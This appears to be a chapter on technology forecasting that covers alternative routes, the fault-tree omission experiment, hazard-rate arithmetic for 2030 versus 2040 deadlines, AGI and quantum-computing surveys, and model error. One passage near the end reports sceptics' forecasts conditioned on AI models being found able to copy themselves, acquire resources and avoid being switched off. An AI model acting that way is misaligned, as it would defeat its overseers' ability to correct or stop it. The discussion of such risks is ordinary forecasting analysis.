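### Technologies that took another route

In *Technology Forecasting*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern mainly argues that a technology needs only one workable approach to succeed. Gwern says pessimists often assume it must work in one particular way, find a step that looks impossible, and don't consider alternatives. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders cite the essay as a warning about overlooking other routes.

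Flight is the clearest example of replacing a step. A critic of the Montgolfier or Wright brothers could have said correctly that their machines would never fly as birds do, but balloons, propellers, jets and rockets all got people into the air without flapping wings. In computing, there was a limit to how small engineers could make vacuum tubes, but they switched to transistors and computers kept improving.

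Engineers can sometimes design around a requirement instead of meeting it. If a virtual reality headset needs a sharper picture than graphics chips can draw quickly enough, its designers can use foveated rendering, which draws only part of the picture in full detail. A forecast that required chips fast enough to draw the whole picture in full detail would have included an unnecessary step.

Gwern also describes how the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme worked on more than one method at once because every route faced serious obstacles. But both could spend almost without limit. In an ordinary field, investors may fund only the most promising route and look for another after it fails. The years lost make success by a forecast's deadline less likely.

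The examples are also biased, because Gwern chose them from technologies that arrived. Any method of human hibernation would have fulfilled Kahn and Wiener's prediction, but nobody found one. The essay shows that a blocked route is weak evidence that a technology will *never* arrive, but it doesn't estimate how often a replacement is found within ten or twenty years.

Gwern accepts that a chain of steps is sometimes the right model, because a law of physics may rule out every route or all the routes may pass through the same bottleneck. Gwern compares two ways of producing human genomes with many chosen traits. Iterated embryo selection would breed successive generations of cells in a laboratory. It depends on turning stem cells into eggs and sperm and back again, and probably only one procedure for doing this is effective. Genome synthesis would build the DNA from scratch, which chemists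 can try to do in several ways. Gwern expected synthesis to come first, even though embryo selection had a considerable head start.

A forecaster should count the ways to perform each function on her list. If she finds only one for a step, she can include that step's probability in the product without adjusting it.

### The fault-tree experiment

Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) found in *Fault Trees* that people assign far too little probability to a line for "something else", which a forecaster might add to cover unknown routes. Their full fault tree for a car that won't start had six named branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, other engine problems, and mischief) and a seventh for all other problems.

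*Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes an experiment in which researchers asked college students to imagine 100 trips delayed by at least a minute because a car would not start, and to estimate how many of the delays came from each branch of a fault tree. One group saw the full tree, and two other groups saw trees with three of the named branches missing. The researchers told all the students that the named categories probably didn't cover every possibility.

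People who noticed the gap should have moved the missing causes into "all other problems". The last column of the table shows what the figure for that category would then have been, based on the answers of people who saw the full tree. The researchers repeated the test with professional mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience.

| Group and missing branches | "Other" on the full tree | "Other" on the pruned tree | What it should have been |
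|---|---|---|---|
| Students: starting, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| Students: battery, fuel, engine | 7.8% | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| Mechanics: starting, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 21.5% | 44.1% |

The students moved only 16% of the missing share into "other" in one version and 28% in the second. They gave most of the rest to the branches they could still see. The battery's share, for example, rose from 26% to 43% when the starting, ignition and mischief branches were missing. In a follow-up study, people who saw a pruned tree also thought a car was less likely to fail to start.

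Slovic and colleagues concluded that the mechanics were almost as insensitive as the students. That seems slightly harsh, since the mechanics moved about 41% of the missing share, although only 16 of them saw the pruned tree and 13 the full one. A later experiment, *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, supports a middle position, because people who knew more about the subject were more accurate and less biased but still did not adjust fully.

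A list of routes to a technology resembles a fault tree, because both list the ways something could happen. The experiment suggests that a forecaster who writes down one route and adds a line for "any other way" will give that line too little probability, making her forecast too low. She may do worse than the mechanics, who had seen cars fail for every reason on the full tree, because the other way may be a method that nobody has invented.

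The same failure to notice omissions can also make a forecast too high, because someone who lists the obstacles to a technology may leave out several. The experiment is therefore a reason to look for both missing obstacles and missing ways around them, but it doesn't justify raising every low forecast.

### The opposite error

Listing more routes can also push a forecast too high. Suppose ten independent routes each have a 2% chance of working. The chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or 18%. A forecaster who estimates 3% for each route gets 26%, and if she adds the ten estimates she gets 30%.

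Reluctance to give extreme probabilities lowers a forecaster's estimate that every step in a long series will succeed, but raises her estimate that at least one of many alternative routes will. If she gives each of ten independent routes at least a 1% chance, her combined estimate will be at least 9.6%. If the correct figure for each route was 0.1%, the combined estimate should have been about 1%.

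Splitting a route can have the same effect. Fischhoff and colleagues found that people gave a branch of the fault tree more importance when they saw it split into two. Two companies trying versions of the same method will both fail if the method doesn't work, even though they may look like two routes.

People seldom write this calculation down. They more often call the case for a technology "disjunctive", meaning that the technology could be developed in many ways, and imply that it must therefore be likely. Without a probability for each route, nobody can check whether the individual chances are too high.

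To balance the AGI forecast's derailment steps, one critic proposed three events that could put a world that was behind schedule back on course for AGI by 2043: an international race, scientific breakthroughs by a superintelligent but expensive AI, and an investment boom. The critic gave each a 5% chance, which raises the forecast from 0.4% to more than 14%. Almost all of that 14% comes from the three 5% figures, which were chosen for illustration. The critic conceded that a world off course would often miss 2043 by decades, which would make getting it back on course much harder than derailing it.

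If each event has a 1% chance, the forecast is about 3%, and if each has a 0.1% chance, it is 0.7%. One of the essay's two authors replied that they had not assigned such events an explicit probability and that it was very reasonable to do so. The forecast can stay close to the original 0.4% if even 0.1% is too high for each event, but a forecaster would need good reasons to be that sure about such loosely defined events.

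## What changes when the target year is 2040 instead of 2030

Each probability in a list of steps is the probability of success by a deadline. Moving the deadline from 2030 to 2040 raises all of them, so their product rises by a much larger factor than any single probability does. A forecaster can therefore give a technology less than 1% by 2030 and more than 10% by 2040 without contradiction. The right gap between the two forecasts depends mainly on how many problems remain and whether people can work on them at the same time.

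### One problem at a constant hazard rate

The hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that somebody solves a problem, given that it is still unsolved. The simplest assumption is that this rate never changes, which roughly fits the record of open mathematical conjectures. To get the chance of a solution over several years, imagine dividing them into many short intervals. The problem stays open only if nobody solves it in any of them. Multiplying all those chances of failure gives e^(−ht), where *h* is the hazard rate, *t* is the number of years and *e* is about 2.718. The chance of a solution is the remainder:

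P(solved within t years) = 1 − e^(−ht)

Suppose the hazard rate is 5% a year. From the start of 2027 there are 4 years to the end of 2030 and 14 to the end of 2040, so *ht* is 0.2 and 0.7. The chance of a solution is 18% by the end of 2030 and 50% by the end of 2040. The longer period is 3.5 times as long, but the probability is only 2.8 times as high, because the extra years add nothing if somebody has already solved the problem.

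Under Laplace's rule, the yearly chance of a solution falls with each year of failure. A problem with a 5% chance of a solution in the next year would have a 17% chance by 2030 and a 42% chance by 2040.

The constant-rate formula also converts a forecast for one date into a forecast for another. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders used it for one of their derailment steps. A 2008 survey had estimated a 10% chance of an engineered pandemic killing more than a billion people by 2100. Assuming a constant annual risk, they converted this to about 0.1% a year, or 2.3% by 2042. They called the assumption "doubtless wrong" but hoped it was not too far wrong.

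### Several problems, in parallel or in order

Now suppose a technology needs solutions to *k* problems with the same hazard rate, and different teams work on all of them from the start. If progress on one problem doesn't affect the others, the chance of solving them all is the single-problem formula multiplied by itself *k* times:

P(all k solved within t years) = (1 − e^(−ht))^k

If a technology needs three problems solved, the chance of solving all of them is 0.6% by the end of 2030 and 13% by the end of 2040. The later date makes solving any given problem 2.8 times as likely and solving all three 21 times as likely.

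Sometimes nobody can start on one problem before solving another. A company may be unable to study how cells behave in a very large tank, for example, until it has a feed cheap enough to fill one. The waiting times then add up. If each problem has the same constant hazard rate once work on it begins, the chance of finishing all of them follows the Erlang distribution, which takes its name from a Danish engineer who studied telephone traffic:

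P(k solved in order within t years) = 1 − e^(−ht) × [1 + ht + (ht)²/2! + … + (ht)^(k−1)/(k−1)!]

Here *k*! means the product of the whole numbers from 1 to *k*. Multiplied by e^(−ht), the terms in the square brackets give the chances that researchers have solved exactly none of the problems, exactly one, and so on up to *k* − 1. Together they cover every case in which the work is unfinished. When *ht* is small, the whole formula is close to something much simpler:

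P ≈ (ht)^k / k!

For three problems that must be solved in order, the simple version gives 0.13% by the end of 2030, close to the exact answer of 0.11%. For 2040 it is much less accurate, giving 5.7% when the exact answer is 3.4%. The simple version divides by *k*! to account for the required order. If three solutions arrived at random times within a short period, they could come in six different orders, and only one of those would be the required order.

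| Problems to solve, each at 5% a year | By end of 2030 | By end of 2040 | Times as likely by 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 18% | 50% | 2.8 |
| Three in parallel | 0.6% | 13% | 21 |
| Three in order | 0.11% | 3.4% | 30 |
| Five in parallel | 0.02% | 3.2% | 165 |
| Five in order | 0.0002% | 0.08% | about 350 |

The later date matters more for technologies that need more breakthroughs. The probability passes 1% in late 2031 if three problems can be worked on in parallel, in 2035 if three must be solved in order, and only in 2052 if five must be solved in order.

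Many people have a clearer sense of 2040 than of 2030, so they may derive the earlier forecast from the later one. Scaling it down in proportion to the time available works if only one problem remains. Counting from 2026, 4 years is 29% of 14, so 10% by 2040 becomes about 3% by 2030. If three problems remain, the hazard rate for each problem that produces 10% by 2040 gives about 0.4% by 2030, whether people must solve them in order or can work on them in parallel. If five remain and people must solve them in order, the 2030 figure is 0.08%.

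The hazard rate and the number of years appear in these formulas only as the product *ht*, so an error in the rate has the same effect as an error in the deadline. If the true rate is 17.5% a year instead of 5%, the forecast for 2030 should be the one she gave for 2040. Few people could rule out an error of that size for an unsolved problem. The methods for estimating a single problem gave ten-year chances from 1% to 39%. The arithmetic behind the 0.0002% for five problems in order is correct, but it would be foolish to use that number as a forecast, because she can't know the hazard rate well enough.

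The forecast for 2040 should also change as problems are solved or remain unsolved. If three problems must be solved in order, the forecast starts at 3.4%. It falls to 1.4% if none has been solved by the end of 2030, but rises to 9% if one has been solved and 39% if two have. A forecaster who still gives 3.4% at that point has either ignored this evidence or changed her mind about something else.

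The mathematics behind the simple formula above also appears in the "hard steps" model of evolution, which the physicist Brandon Carter proposed in 1983 and the economist Robin Hanson later developed. Suppose intelligent life requires several steps in order, each of which would usually take much longer than a planet stays habitable. The chance that all of them happen in time then grows as a power of the time available. On the rare planets where they all do, the steps tend to be evenly spaced, even if some are much harder than others, and the last tends to come late.

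A technology that needs several hard breakthroughs would also tend to arrive late in the period, if it arrived by the target year. In the example with five problems solved in order, if the technology arrives by the end of 2040, its average arrival date is the middle of 2038. This supports Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's expectation that AGI, if it came by 2043, would come near the end of the period.

### Uncertain speed, fixed delays and acceleration

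Now suppose the forecaster doesn't know the hazard rate. She thinks research is equally likely to be slow, with a rate of 1% a year for each problem, or fast, with a rate of 9%, so the average is still 5%. With three problems in parallel, the chance of success by 2030 is 0.006% if research is slow and 2.8% if it is fast, for an average of 1.4%. By 2040 the average is 18%. Compared with a known rate of 5%, this uncertainty more than doubles the forecast for 2030 but raises the forecast for 2040 by less than half.

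A fixed delay reduces the 2030 forecast proportionally more than the 2040 one. If a company needs three years to build and test a factory after the last breakthrough, the breakthroughs must all come within 1 year to meet the 2030 deadline, or within 11 years to meet the 2040 one. If each of three problems, worked on in parallel, has a constant 5% annual chance of being solved, the chance of solving all three in time is 0.01% for 2030 and 7.6% for 2040. If building and testing take four years or more, the 2030 forecast falls to zero, except for the chance that the delay turns out shorter.

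Research may also speed up. If the hazard rate starts at 5% and grows by a tenth every year, it reaches 19% by the end of 2040. This growth raises the 2040 forecast from 13% to 46%, but it raises the 2030 forecast only from 0.6% to 1.0% because the rate has had little time to grow by then.

| Assumption, for three problems in parallel | By end of 2030 | By end of 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% a year for each problem | 0.6% | 13% |
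| Either 1% or 9% a year, equally likely | 1.4% | 18% |
| 5% a year, then three years of building and testing | 0.01% | 7.6% |
| 5% a year at first, growing by a tenth each year | 1.0% | 46% |

A forecast for 2040 depends heavily on whether research will accelerate, and AI forecasters disagree about this. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders accept that AI might speed up its own development but think a sudden surge is unlikely. They point out that steam engines made it cheaper to mine the coal that powered them, yet British income per person never grew by more than 1% a year in the 1700s. Computers have also long helped to design chips without any visible jump in the rate of improvement. They argue that limited willingness to pay for research held it back more in 2023 than a shortage of clever researchers did, and that chip factories and power stations take years to build however clever the designers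 are.

A later example from mathematics supports the other side. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that he developed it with Anthropic's model Claude, and that two organisations certified the 17 million lines of computer-checkable proof the next day. A hazard rate estimated from a century and a half of failed human attempts would have been far too low for the last few years of that period.

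The example is much weaker evidence about steps that require physical work. A computer can check a proof in a day, but testing whether a tank of animal cells stays sterile for a month takes at least a month. A forecaster considering both kinds of step should probably assume that the hazard rate rises faster for the theoretical ones.

### From 0.4% by 2043 to 41% by 2100

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders applied their method to AGI by 2100 to test whether the method could ever give a high probability. The last column of the table shows their probability for 2100 divided by their probability for 2043.

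| Step | By 2043 | By 2100 | Times as likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms for AGI | 60% | 85% | 1.4 |
| Learning faster than humans | 40% | not needed | 2.5 |
| Running costs below $25 an hour | 16% | 75% | 4.7 |
| Cheap, good robots | 60% | 90% | 1.5 |
| Expansion of chips and power | 46% | 99% | 2.2 |
| No derailment by regulation | 70% | 90% | 1.3 |
| No delay caused by AI | 90% | 95% | 1.06 |
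| No derailment by war | 70% | 90% | 1.3 |
| No derailment by pandemics | 90% | 95% | 1.06 |
| No derailment by depressions | 95% | 98% | 1.03 |
| All steps | 0.4% | 41% | about 100 |

Running costs, faster learning, and the expansion of chips and power together raise the forecast probability 25-fold. Algorithms and robots together roughly double it, and the five derailment steps nearly double it again.

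The three large changes have different reasons. Running costs change because Allyn-Feuer and Sanders think something other than silicon could plausibly replace today's chips by 2100, but consider this far-fetched by 2043. The learning step drops out because even an AGI invented in 2070 would have decades to learn. Factories stop being much of an obstacle because almost eighty years is enough time to build them. They say that doubting this would be the same mistake as arguing in 1880 that manufacturers could never make enough cars for every household.

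Their 2100 figures depart from a constant hazard rate in both directions. A rate that gives a 60% chance of the algorithms within twenty years would give about 97% by 2100, but they chose 85%. Evidently they have some doubt that people can invent such algorithms at all, and extra decades do little to reduce it. The same calculation gives 49% for running costs, but they chose 75% because they expect the chance of a new kind of computer to grow.

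Moving the deadline from 2043 to 2100 raises the chance of avoiding derailment, even though more wars and pandemics can happen in that time, because a delay counts only if it pushes AGI past the deadline. A war in 2035 that set research back by fifteen years would almost always rule out AGI by 2043, but it would leave fifty years before 2100.

The 41% estimate for 2100 shows that multiplying probabilities doesn't always give a tiny answer. But it doesn't independently check the 0.4% estimate for 2043, because the same two people chose the probabilities in both columns. If they were too cautious about every step before 2043, they could still have reached a reasonable number for 2100, when most of the steps are close to certain.

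Their forecast is also much closer to Beckstead's for the later date. They give 41% for 2100, and Beckstead gives 60%.

### Forecasts of AGI for 2030, 2050 and 2100

The XPT question about Nick Bostrom affirming that AGI exists covered three dates. Hadshar gives the medians.

| Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (27 to 32 people) | 1.0% | 20.5% | 74.8% |
| All experts (12 to 15 people) | 3.0% | 45.5% | 85.0% |
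| AI specialists among them (5 people) | 9.0% | 46.0% | 87.0% |

All three groups stopped updating on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The superforecasters' and the full expert group's forecasts for 2030 differed by a factor of three, but their forecasts for 2100 hardly differed. Beckstead and his two critics showed much the same pattern. The 9% that people sometimes contrast with the superforecasters' 1% came from only five specialists.

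The superforecasters' medians are very close to the probabilities from a simple model in which AGI needs three breakthroughs, pursued in parallel, each with a hazard rate of about 3.2% a year from the day the forecasts closed. The model gives a 1.2% chance of AGI by the end of 2030, 20.5% by 2050 and 77% by 2100. If AGI needed only one breakthrough and had the same 20.5% chance by 2050, the chance would be 6% by 2030 and 47% by 2100.

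The superforecasters' answers have the shape that several missing breakthroughs would produce, with very little probability in the first eight years and a great deal in the following decades. Some XPT teams gave that reason in their written summaries, citing experts who thought that enlarging existing AI models would not be enough without another fundamental breakthrough. This doesn't show that the superforecasters counted three problems, because a single hazard rate that rises for several decades could produce much the same figures. The model also fits the experts' answers less well. If it matches their 45.5% for 2050, it gives 4% for 2030 and 95% for 2100.

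Changing the definition of AGI could affect a forecast more than adding decades to the deadline. In a survey after the tournament, 78 superforecasters gave a median of 13% to AGI by 2070, defined as cheap AI that could fully replace human labour or an equally profound transformation. Superforecasters had earlier given 20.5% to Bostrom affirming by 2050 that AGI exists. The survey offered no reward for accuracy and reached more people, so the groups aren't strictly comparable. Hadshar also reports when superforecasters expected a single AI system to pass four tests, including a two-hour conversation with a judge trying to expose it as a machine. Their median date was 2060, with a 90% interval from 2035 to 2120, so they gave it about a 5% chance of happening before 2035.

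The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which has more than 330 experts and 60 superforecasters, provides a larger and newer set of forecasts. In April and May 2026 it considered an AI system that outperforms strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of their labour. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming this happened, the median expert gave a 25% chance that it would happen by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065.

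Those dates are conditional, so anyone who wants a forecast for 2040 has to multiply their probabilities by the 80%. That gives roughly a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. These figures are approximate because they come from multiplying medians. Treating 2050 as the year when AGI has an even chance of having arrived would overstate the panel's forecast by ten percentage points. The superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

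### Quantum computers that can break encryption

Forecasts for quantum computers show the effect of a later target date in a field other than AI. Since 2019, the Global Risk Institute, a Canadian research body, and the company evolutionQ have regularly surveyed experts on when a quantum computer will be able to break RSA-2048, a widely used form of encryption, within 24 hours. The experts choose from ranges of likelihood, and the reports give averages based on both a pessimistic and an optimistic reading of each range.

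In the latest survey, Mosca and Piani's *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025*, 26 experts put the chance of a cryptographically relevant quantum computer at 28–49% within ten years and 51–70% within fifteen. The report is dated 9 March 2026 (PostQuantum, *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025*, 2026), and HSBC's *Increasing focus on quantum timelines demands a disciplined response* takes the ten-year figure to mean 2035, so the fifteen-year figure applies to about 2040. If the hazard rate were constant, a 28–49% chance over ten years would imply only 39–64% over fifteen, so the experts expect the rate to rise or think that several problems remain.

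Earlier surveys show this more clearly because they include a date only five years away.

| Survey, optimistic reading | Within 5 years | Within 10 years | Within 10 years at a constant hazard rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 6% | 27% | 12% |
| 2023 | 11% | 31% | 21% |
| 2024 | 14% | 34% | 26% |

The 2022 and 2023 figures come from the Global Risk Institute's *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2023 Executive Summary*, and the 2024 figures from Mosca and Piani (2024), *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2024 Executive Summary*. The last column extends each five-year figure to ten years at a constant rate. The experts' ten-year averages are higher than the figures in that column, and disagreement among the experts can't explain the difference. If each expert assumed a constant rate, but some assumed a faster one than others, the ten-year average would be lower than the last column.

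In 2022 the experts' average forecasts resembled the pattern for three problems that must be solved in order, which have a 6% chance of being solved within five years if they have a 27% chance within ten. By 2024 the averages fell between the patterns for one problem and for two solved in order. The experts may have thought engineers had completed some of the steps or, just as plausibly, may have expected research to speed up sooner.

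The requirements have also been changing. HSBC recalls that when it started its quantum programme, four years before writing, a widely cited estimate held that breaking RSA encryption would take 20 million physical qubits. Such estimates have since fallen sharply. A forecaster who compared engineering progress with the old figure would have set her probability for 2040 too low, because she would have ignored improvements in the method of attack.

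The surveys also measure opinion, not the hazard. On the pessimistic reading, the ten-year figure rose from 19% in the 2024 survey to 28% in the next one. Moving the ten-year window forward by a year can explain only a small part of this rise, so most of it must come from new evidence, a different mix of experts or a change of mood.

### LEAP forecasts of a solved Millennium Prize Problem

The Millennium Prize Problems are seven mathematical problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute, an American foundation, offers a million dollars each. The LEAP panel estimated the probability that AI would solve one, or substantially help to solve one, by 2027, 2030 and 2040. For 2030, the median forecast was 20.4% among experts and 20.5% among superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. *The Longitudinal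 Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports a median expert forecast of 60% for 2040.

The superforecaster in the title is Dan Mayland, who gave 2%, 40% and 80% for the three dates. He took "solved" to mean that the Clay institute had accepted the solution. Its rules require a proposed solution to have been in print for at least two years and to have won general acceptance among mathematicians. For the institute to accept a solution by the end of 2027, somebody would have had to publish it by the end of 2025, so he gave a probability close to zero for the first date. The rule mattered much less for 2040, by which time he thought very powerful AI would quite likely exist.

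The same delay could explain the panel's median for 2030. If the hazard rate is constant from the autumn of 2025 and gives a 60% probability by the end of 2040, it gives about 27% by the end of 2030. Taking two years off both periods lowers the 2030 figure to about 20%, almost exactly the panel's median. Mayland suspected that the fine print had lowered other people's forecasts, though he also thought some of them might not have seen an optimistic statement by the head of Google DeepMind.

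Recent events show how far recognition can lag behind a breakthrough. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced in September that an internal AI system had proved that the equations of fluid motion can break down. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reports that the Clay institute called the problem "apparently" settled but promised an unhurried review, and that OpenAI did not intend to claim the prize. The Riemann proof followed in November, and International Business Times reports that the institute had not decided whether to award the prize for it. Under the two-year rule, no prize for either result could come before the second half of 2028. On Mayland's reading, his 2% for 2027 was a sensible forecast even though the mathematics was done in 2026.

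The expert panellists disagreed widely about 2040. The most optimistic quarter gave a probability of at least 81%, and the most pessimistic quarter gave at most 30% (Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). With a constant hazard rate, these answers imply yearly chances of about 10% and 2%.

Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) has forecasters spread their probability over a range of dates instead of forecasting each deadline separately, so nobody can accidentally give a later deadline a lower probability than an earlier one. Its 17 forecasters put 26.5% on a solution before 2030, 50% by December 2035 and 75% by August 2045. The AI has to work independently, which makes the question harder than LEAP's, but a peer-reviewed publication is enough, with no two-year wait.

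### How well people respond to deadlines

People who are asked about only one deadline often give nearly the same probability whatever the deadline is. Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner's *Superforecasting* (2015) describes an experiment by Barbara Mellers in the Good Judgment Project. Some forecasters estimated the chance that the Assad regime in Syria would fall within three months, and others the chance that it would fall within six. Ordinary volunteers gave averages of 40% for three months and 41% for six, while superforecasters gave 15% and 24%.

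At a constant hazard rate, a 15% chance over three months implies 28% over six, so the superforecasters adjusted almost enough. The ordinary volunteers' 40% implies 64%, but they barely adjusted. The volunteers seem to have judged how shaky the regime was and reported that impression as a probability. Someone who judges how far-fetched a technology sounds could make the same mistake and give it 1% by 2030 and 1% by 2040.

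Mellers's experiment covered political events over months, so superforecasters may adjust their probabilities less well for deadlines when forecasting decades of research. The large differences between dates in the XPT and LEAP don't settle whether they do, because participants saw all the dates in the same question and would know that the probability should be higher for 2040 than for 2030. A better test would give the two deadlines to different people, as Mellers did.

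The wording of a question can matter more than its target year. In a 2023 survey of more than 2,700 AI researchers, some were asked when unaided machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, and their median answer was 2047. Others were asked the same about every *occupation*, and their median answer was 2116. Since occupations consist of tasks, machines that can do every task should also be able to do every occupation, yet the median for occupations was 69 years later.

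The order of the questions may have contributed to the later date for occupations. Before forecasting when all occupations would be automated, researchers considered particular ones, including surgeon and AI researcher. Thinking about the hardest jobs may have reminded them of obstacles they had not thought of when asked about "tasks". If so, the later date may be the more careful forecast, although the researchers may also have confused what machines would be able to do with what employers would use them for.

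AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* combines the two versions of the survey question and recommends reporting that the median expert gives a 20% chance by 2048 and 80% by 2103. Researchers who saw only the "tasks" wording had given a 50% chance by almost the same year as the combined 20%. The combined figures also don't show how much the experts disagreed. A quarter of them gave less than 1% for 2048, and another quarter gave more than 60%.

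In LEAP's most quoted forecast for 2030, the average expert gave a 23% chance to a scenario of rapid AI progress, according to Wladawsky-Berger. The question was which of three scenarios reality would match most closely, so the 23% also covers futures that fall somewhat short of the rapid scenario. The chance that everything in that scenario comes true by 2030 should be lower.

Forecasters can check their forecasts for 2030 and 2040 against each other by working out the chance they imply for each year. Someone who gives a technology 1% by 2030 and 2% by 2040 puts about 0.25% on each of the first four years and only 0.1% on each of the next ten. If several breakthroughs are missing, the yearly chance should normally rise at first, because the last breakthrough is unlikely to come early. The forecaster would need a reason to expect the yearly chance to fall, such as a burst of funding that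 ends in 2030. Otherwise one of the two numbers is wrong, and if she is confident that three problems remain, the 1% is probably too high or the 2% too low.

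## When 0.1% is justified instead of 1%

A forecast of 1% means odds of 99 to 1 against a technology arriving in time, and a forecast of 0.1% means odds of 999 to 1 against. In odds, the two forecasts are about as far apart as 5% and 35%, even though both come across as "almost certainly not" in conversation.

A forecaster needs evidence about ten times as strong to justify 0.1% as to justify 1%. The strength of evidence is its likelihood ratio, which here is the probability of the evidence if the technology misses the deadline divided by its probability if the technology meets the deadline. Multiplying the odds against the technology by this ratio gives the new odds. Suppose the forecaster would have given 10%, or odds of 9 to 1 against, before learning any details. She then needs evidence with a ratio of 11 to reach 1% and 111 to reach 0.1%.

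Each additional required step with an even chance of success halves the forecast, so lowering it from 1% to 0.1% takes about 3.3 more steps. The chance must be even given that all the earlier steps succeeded. Four more problems that each looked like a coin flip at the outset may not be enough, because solving the earlier problems can make the later ones easier to solve.

A single event can also change a forecast tenfold. After the XPT, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI. The sceptics gave a 0.1% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the others gave 25%. *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) is an interview with the institute's research director about the results. The sceptics said they would raise their forecast to 1% if an independent evaluator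 concluded by 2030 that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. They put the chance of that conclusion at about 1%.

Those answers are consistent, and a forecaster can check whether hers are too. As in a conditional tree, her forecast has to equal the average of the forecasts she would make after each possible piece of news, weighted by how likely she thinks that news is. If she would raise her forecast from 0.1% to 1% on hearing that somebody had built a working prototype, and she thinks there is more than a 10% chance of hearing that, then 0.1% is too low.

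### The chance that the argument is wrong

Anyone who multiplies enough probabilities can reach 0.1%, or 0.0001%. What should stop her from believing the answer is model error, the possibility that the argument behind the number is itself flawed. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg set out the problem in *Probing the Improbable* (2010), which discusses how sure physicists could be that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, would not cause a disaster. If X is the event:

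P(X) = P(X | argument sound) × P(argument sound) + P(X | argument flawed) × P(argument flawed)

Suppose the step probabilities multiply to 0.01%. The forecaster thinks there is a 5% chance that her list of steps is badly flawed, and in that case she would give the technology a 10% chance. The case where her list is sound contributes 0.0095%, and the case where it is flawed contributes 0.5%, so her forecast should be about 0.5%, or about fifty times the product. Nearly all of this comes from the case where her list is flawed, so adding five more obstacles to the list would hardly change the forecast.

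The next table repeats the calculation with other figures. The product of the steps is 0.01% throughout.

| Chance that the argument is flawed | Event has a 1% chance if so | 3% chance if so | 10% chance if so |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.02% | 0.04% | 0.11% |
| 5% | 0.06% | 0.16% | 0.51% |
| 20% | 0.21% | 0.61% | 2.0% |

Even very good calculations sometimes fail. American physicists expected Castle Bravo, a hydrogen bomb test in March 1954, to release about as much energy as 6 million tonnes of TNT. It released as much as about 15 million tonnes, because they had assumed that one of the two forms of lithium in the bomb would hardly react. No margin of error on the original figure would have covered this, since the mistake was in the physics they had left out. There are more ways to make such a mistake when listing the breakthroughs a technology needs than when calculating a bomb's energy,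 and nobody can test the list in advance.

Model error matters a great deal for Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's AGI forecast. A forecaster who sees a 5% chance of a serious flaw in their ten steps, and who would accept Beckstead's 20% if there were one, should give AGI by 2043 a probability of about 1.4%. Their essay's title claims only that the probability is below 1%. She can agree with the title if she puts the chance of a flaw below about 3%, which is a lot of confidence to have in a new framework for an unprecedented event. If she instead fell back on 8%, Davidson's figure for an easier kind of AGI by 2036, she could put the chance of a flaw at nearly 8% and still agree with the title.

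The result depends heavily on the fallback, the forecast she would make without the argument. People rarely examine it. She would still know the base rates and that several problems are unsolved. The fallback also has to average over flaws that make a forecast too high, such as overlooking an obstacle. For a perpetual motion machine, it would be tiny. The formula doesn't justify giving everything at least half a percent because of model error, as critics sometimes do.

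She can also count the same doubt twice. The 16% for running costs already allows for enormous uncertainty about how much computation AGI needs, because Allyn-Feuer and Sanders used a very wide probability distribution. She should count doubts about that quantity in the step's probability and not again in the chance that the argument is flawed. The formula should cover only the remaining doubts about whether all the steps are necessary, whether the conditional probabilities were really conditional, and whether the arithmetic is correct.

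### What takes a forecast below 0.1%

The easiest way to justify a very low probability is to show that there isn't enough time. Suppose someone asks whether producers will sell more than 50 million tonnes of cultured meat in 2027, about a tenth of the world's meat and seafood. Even if researchers solved every scientific problem by the end of 2026, companies could not finance, build and start up the factories in time. A forecaster can go well below 0.1% here without estimating the probability of each step. But she should check her estimate of the minimum time needed against the fastest anyone has built something similar when money was not a constraint.

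At 0.1%, the chance of resolving the question wrongly begins to matter. If the people who run a forecasting site wrongly accept an exaggerated press release once in a thousand questions, that mistake alone has a probability of 0.1%.

A second, independent argument against the technology does more to justify a 0.1% forecast than extra steps in the first argument. For example, a technology might face both a physical limit and a legal ban, either of which would keep it off the market. If the forecaster gives each argument a 5% chance of being flawed, and the flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is 0.25%. If the technology would then have a 10% chance of reaching the market, model error adds 0.025% to the forecast, compared with 0.5% if there were only one argument.

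For this to work, the barriers have to be of different kinds. Two arguments from the same person that use the same estimate of research speed will tend to fail together. If a flaw in one raised the chance of a flaw in the other to 30%, model error would contribute 0.15%, and the forecast would be back above 0.1%. She also needs to have looked for ways around each barrier, because overlooking one is among the most common flaws.

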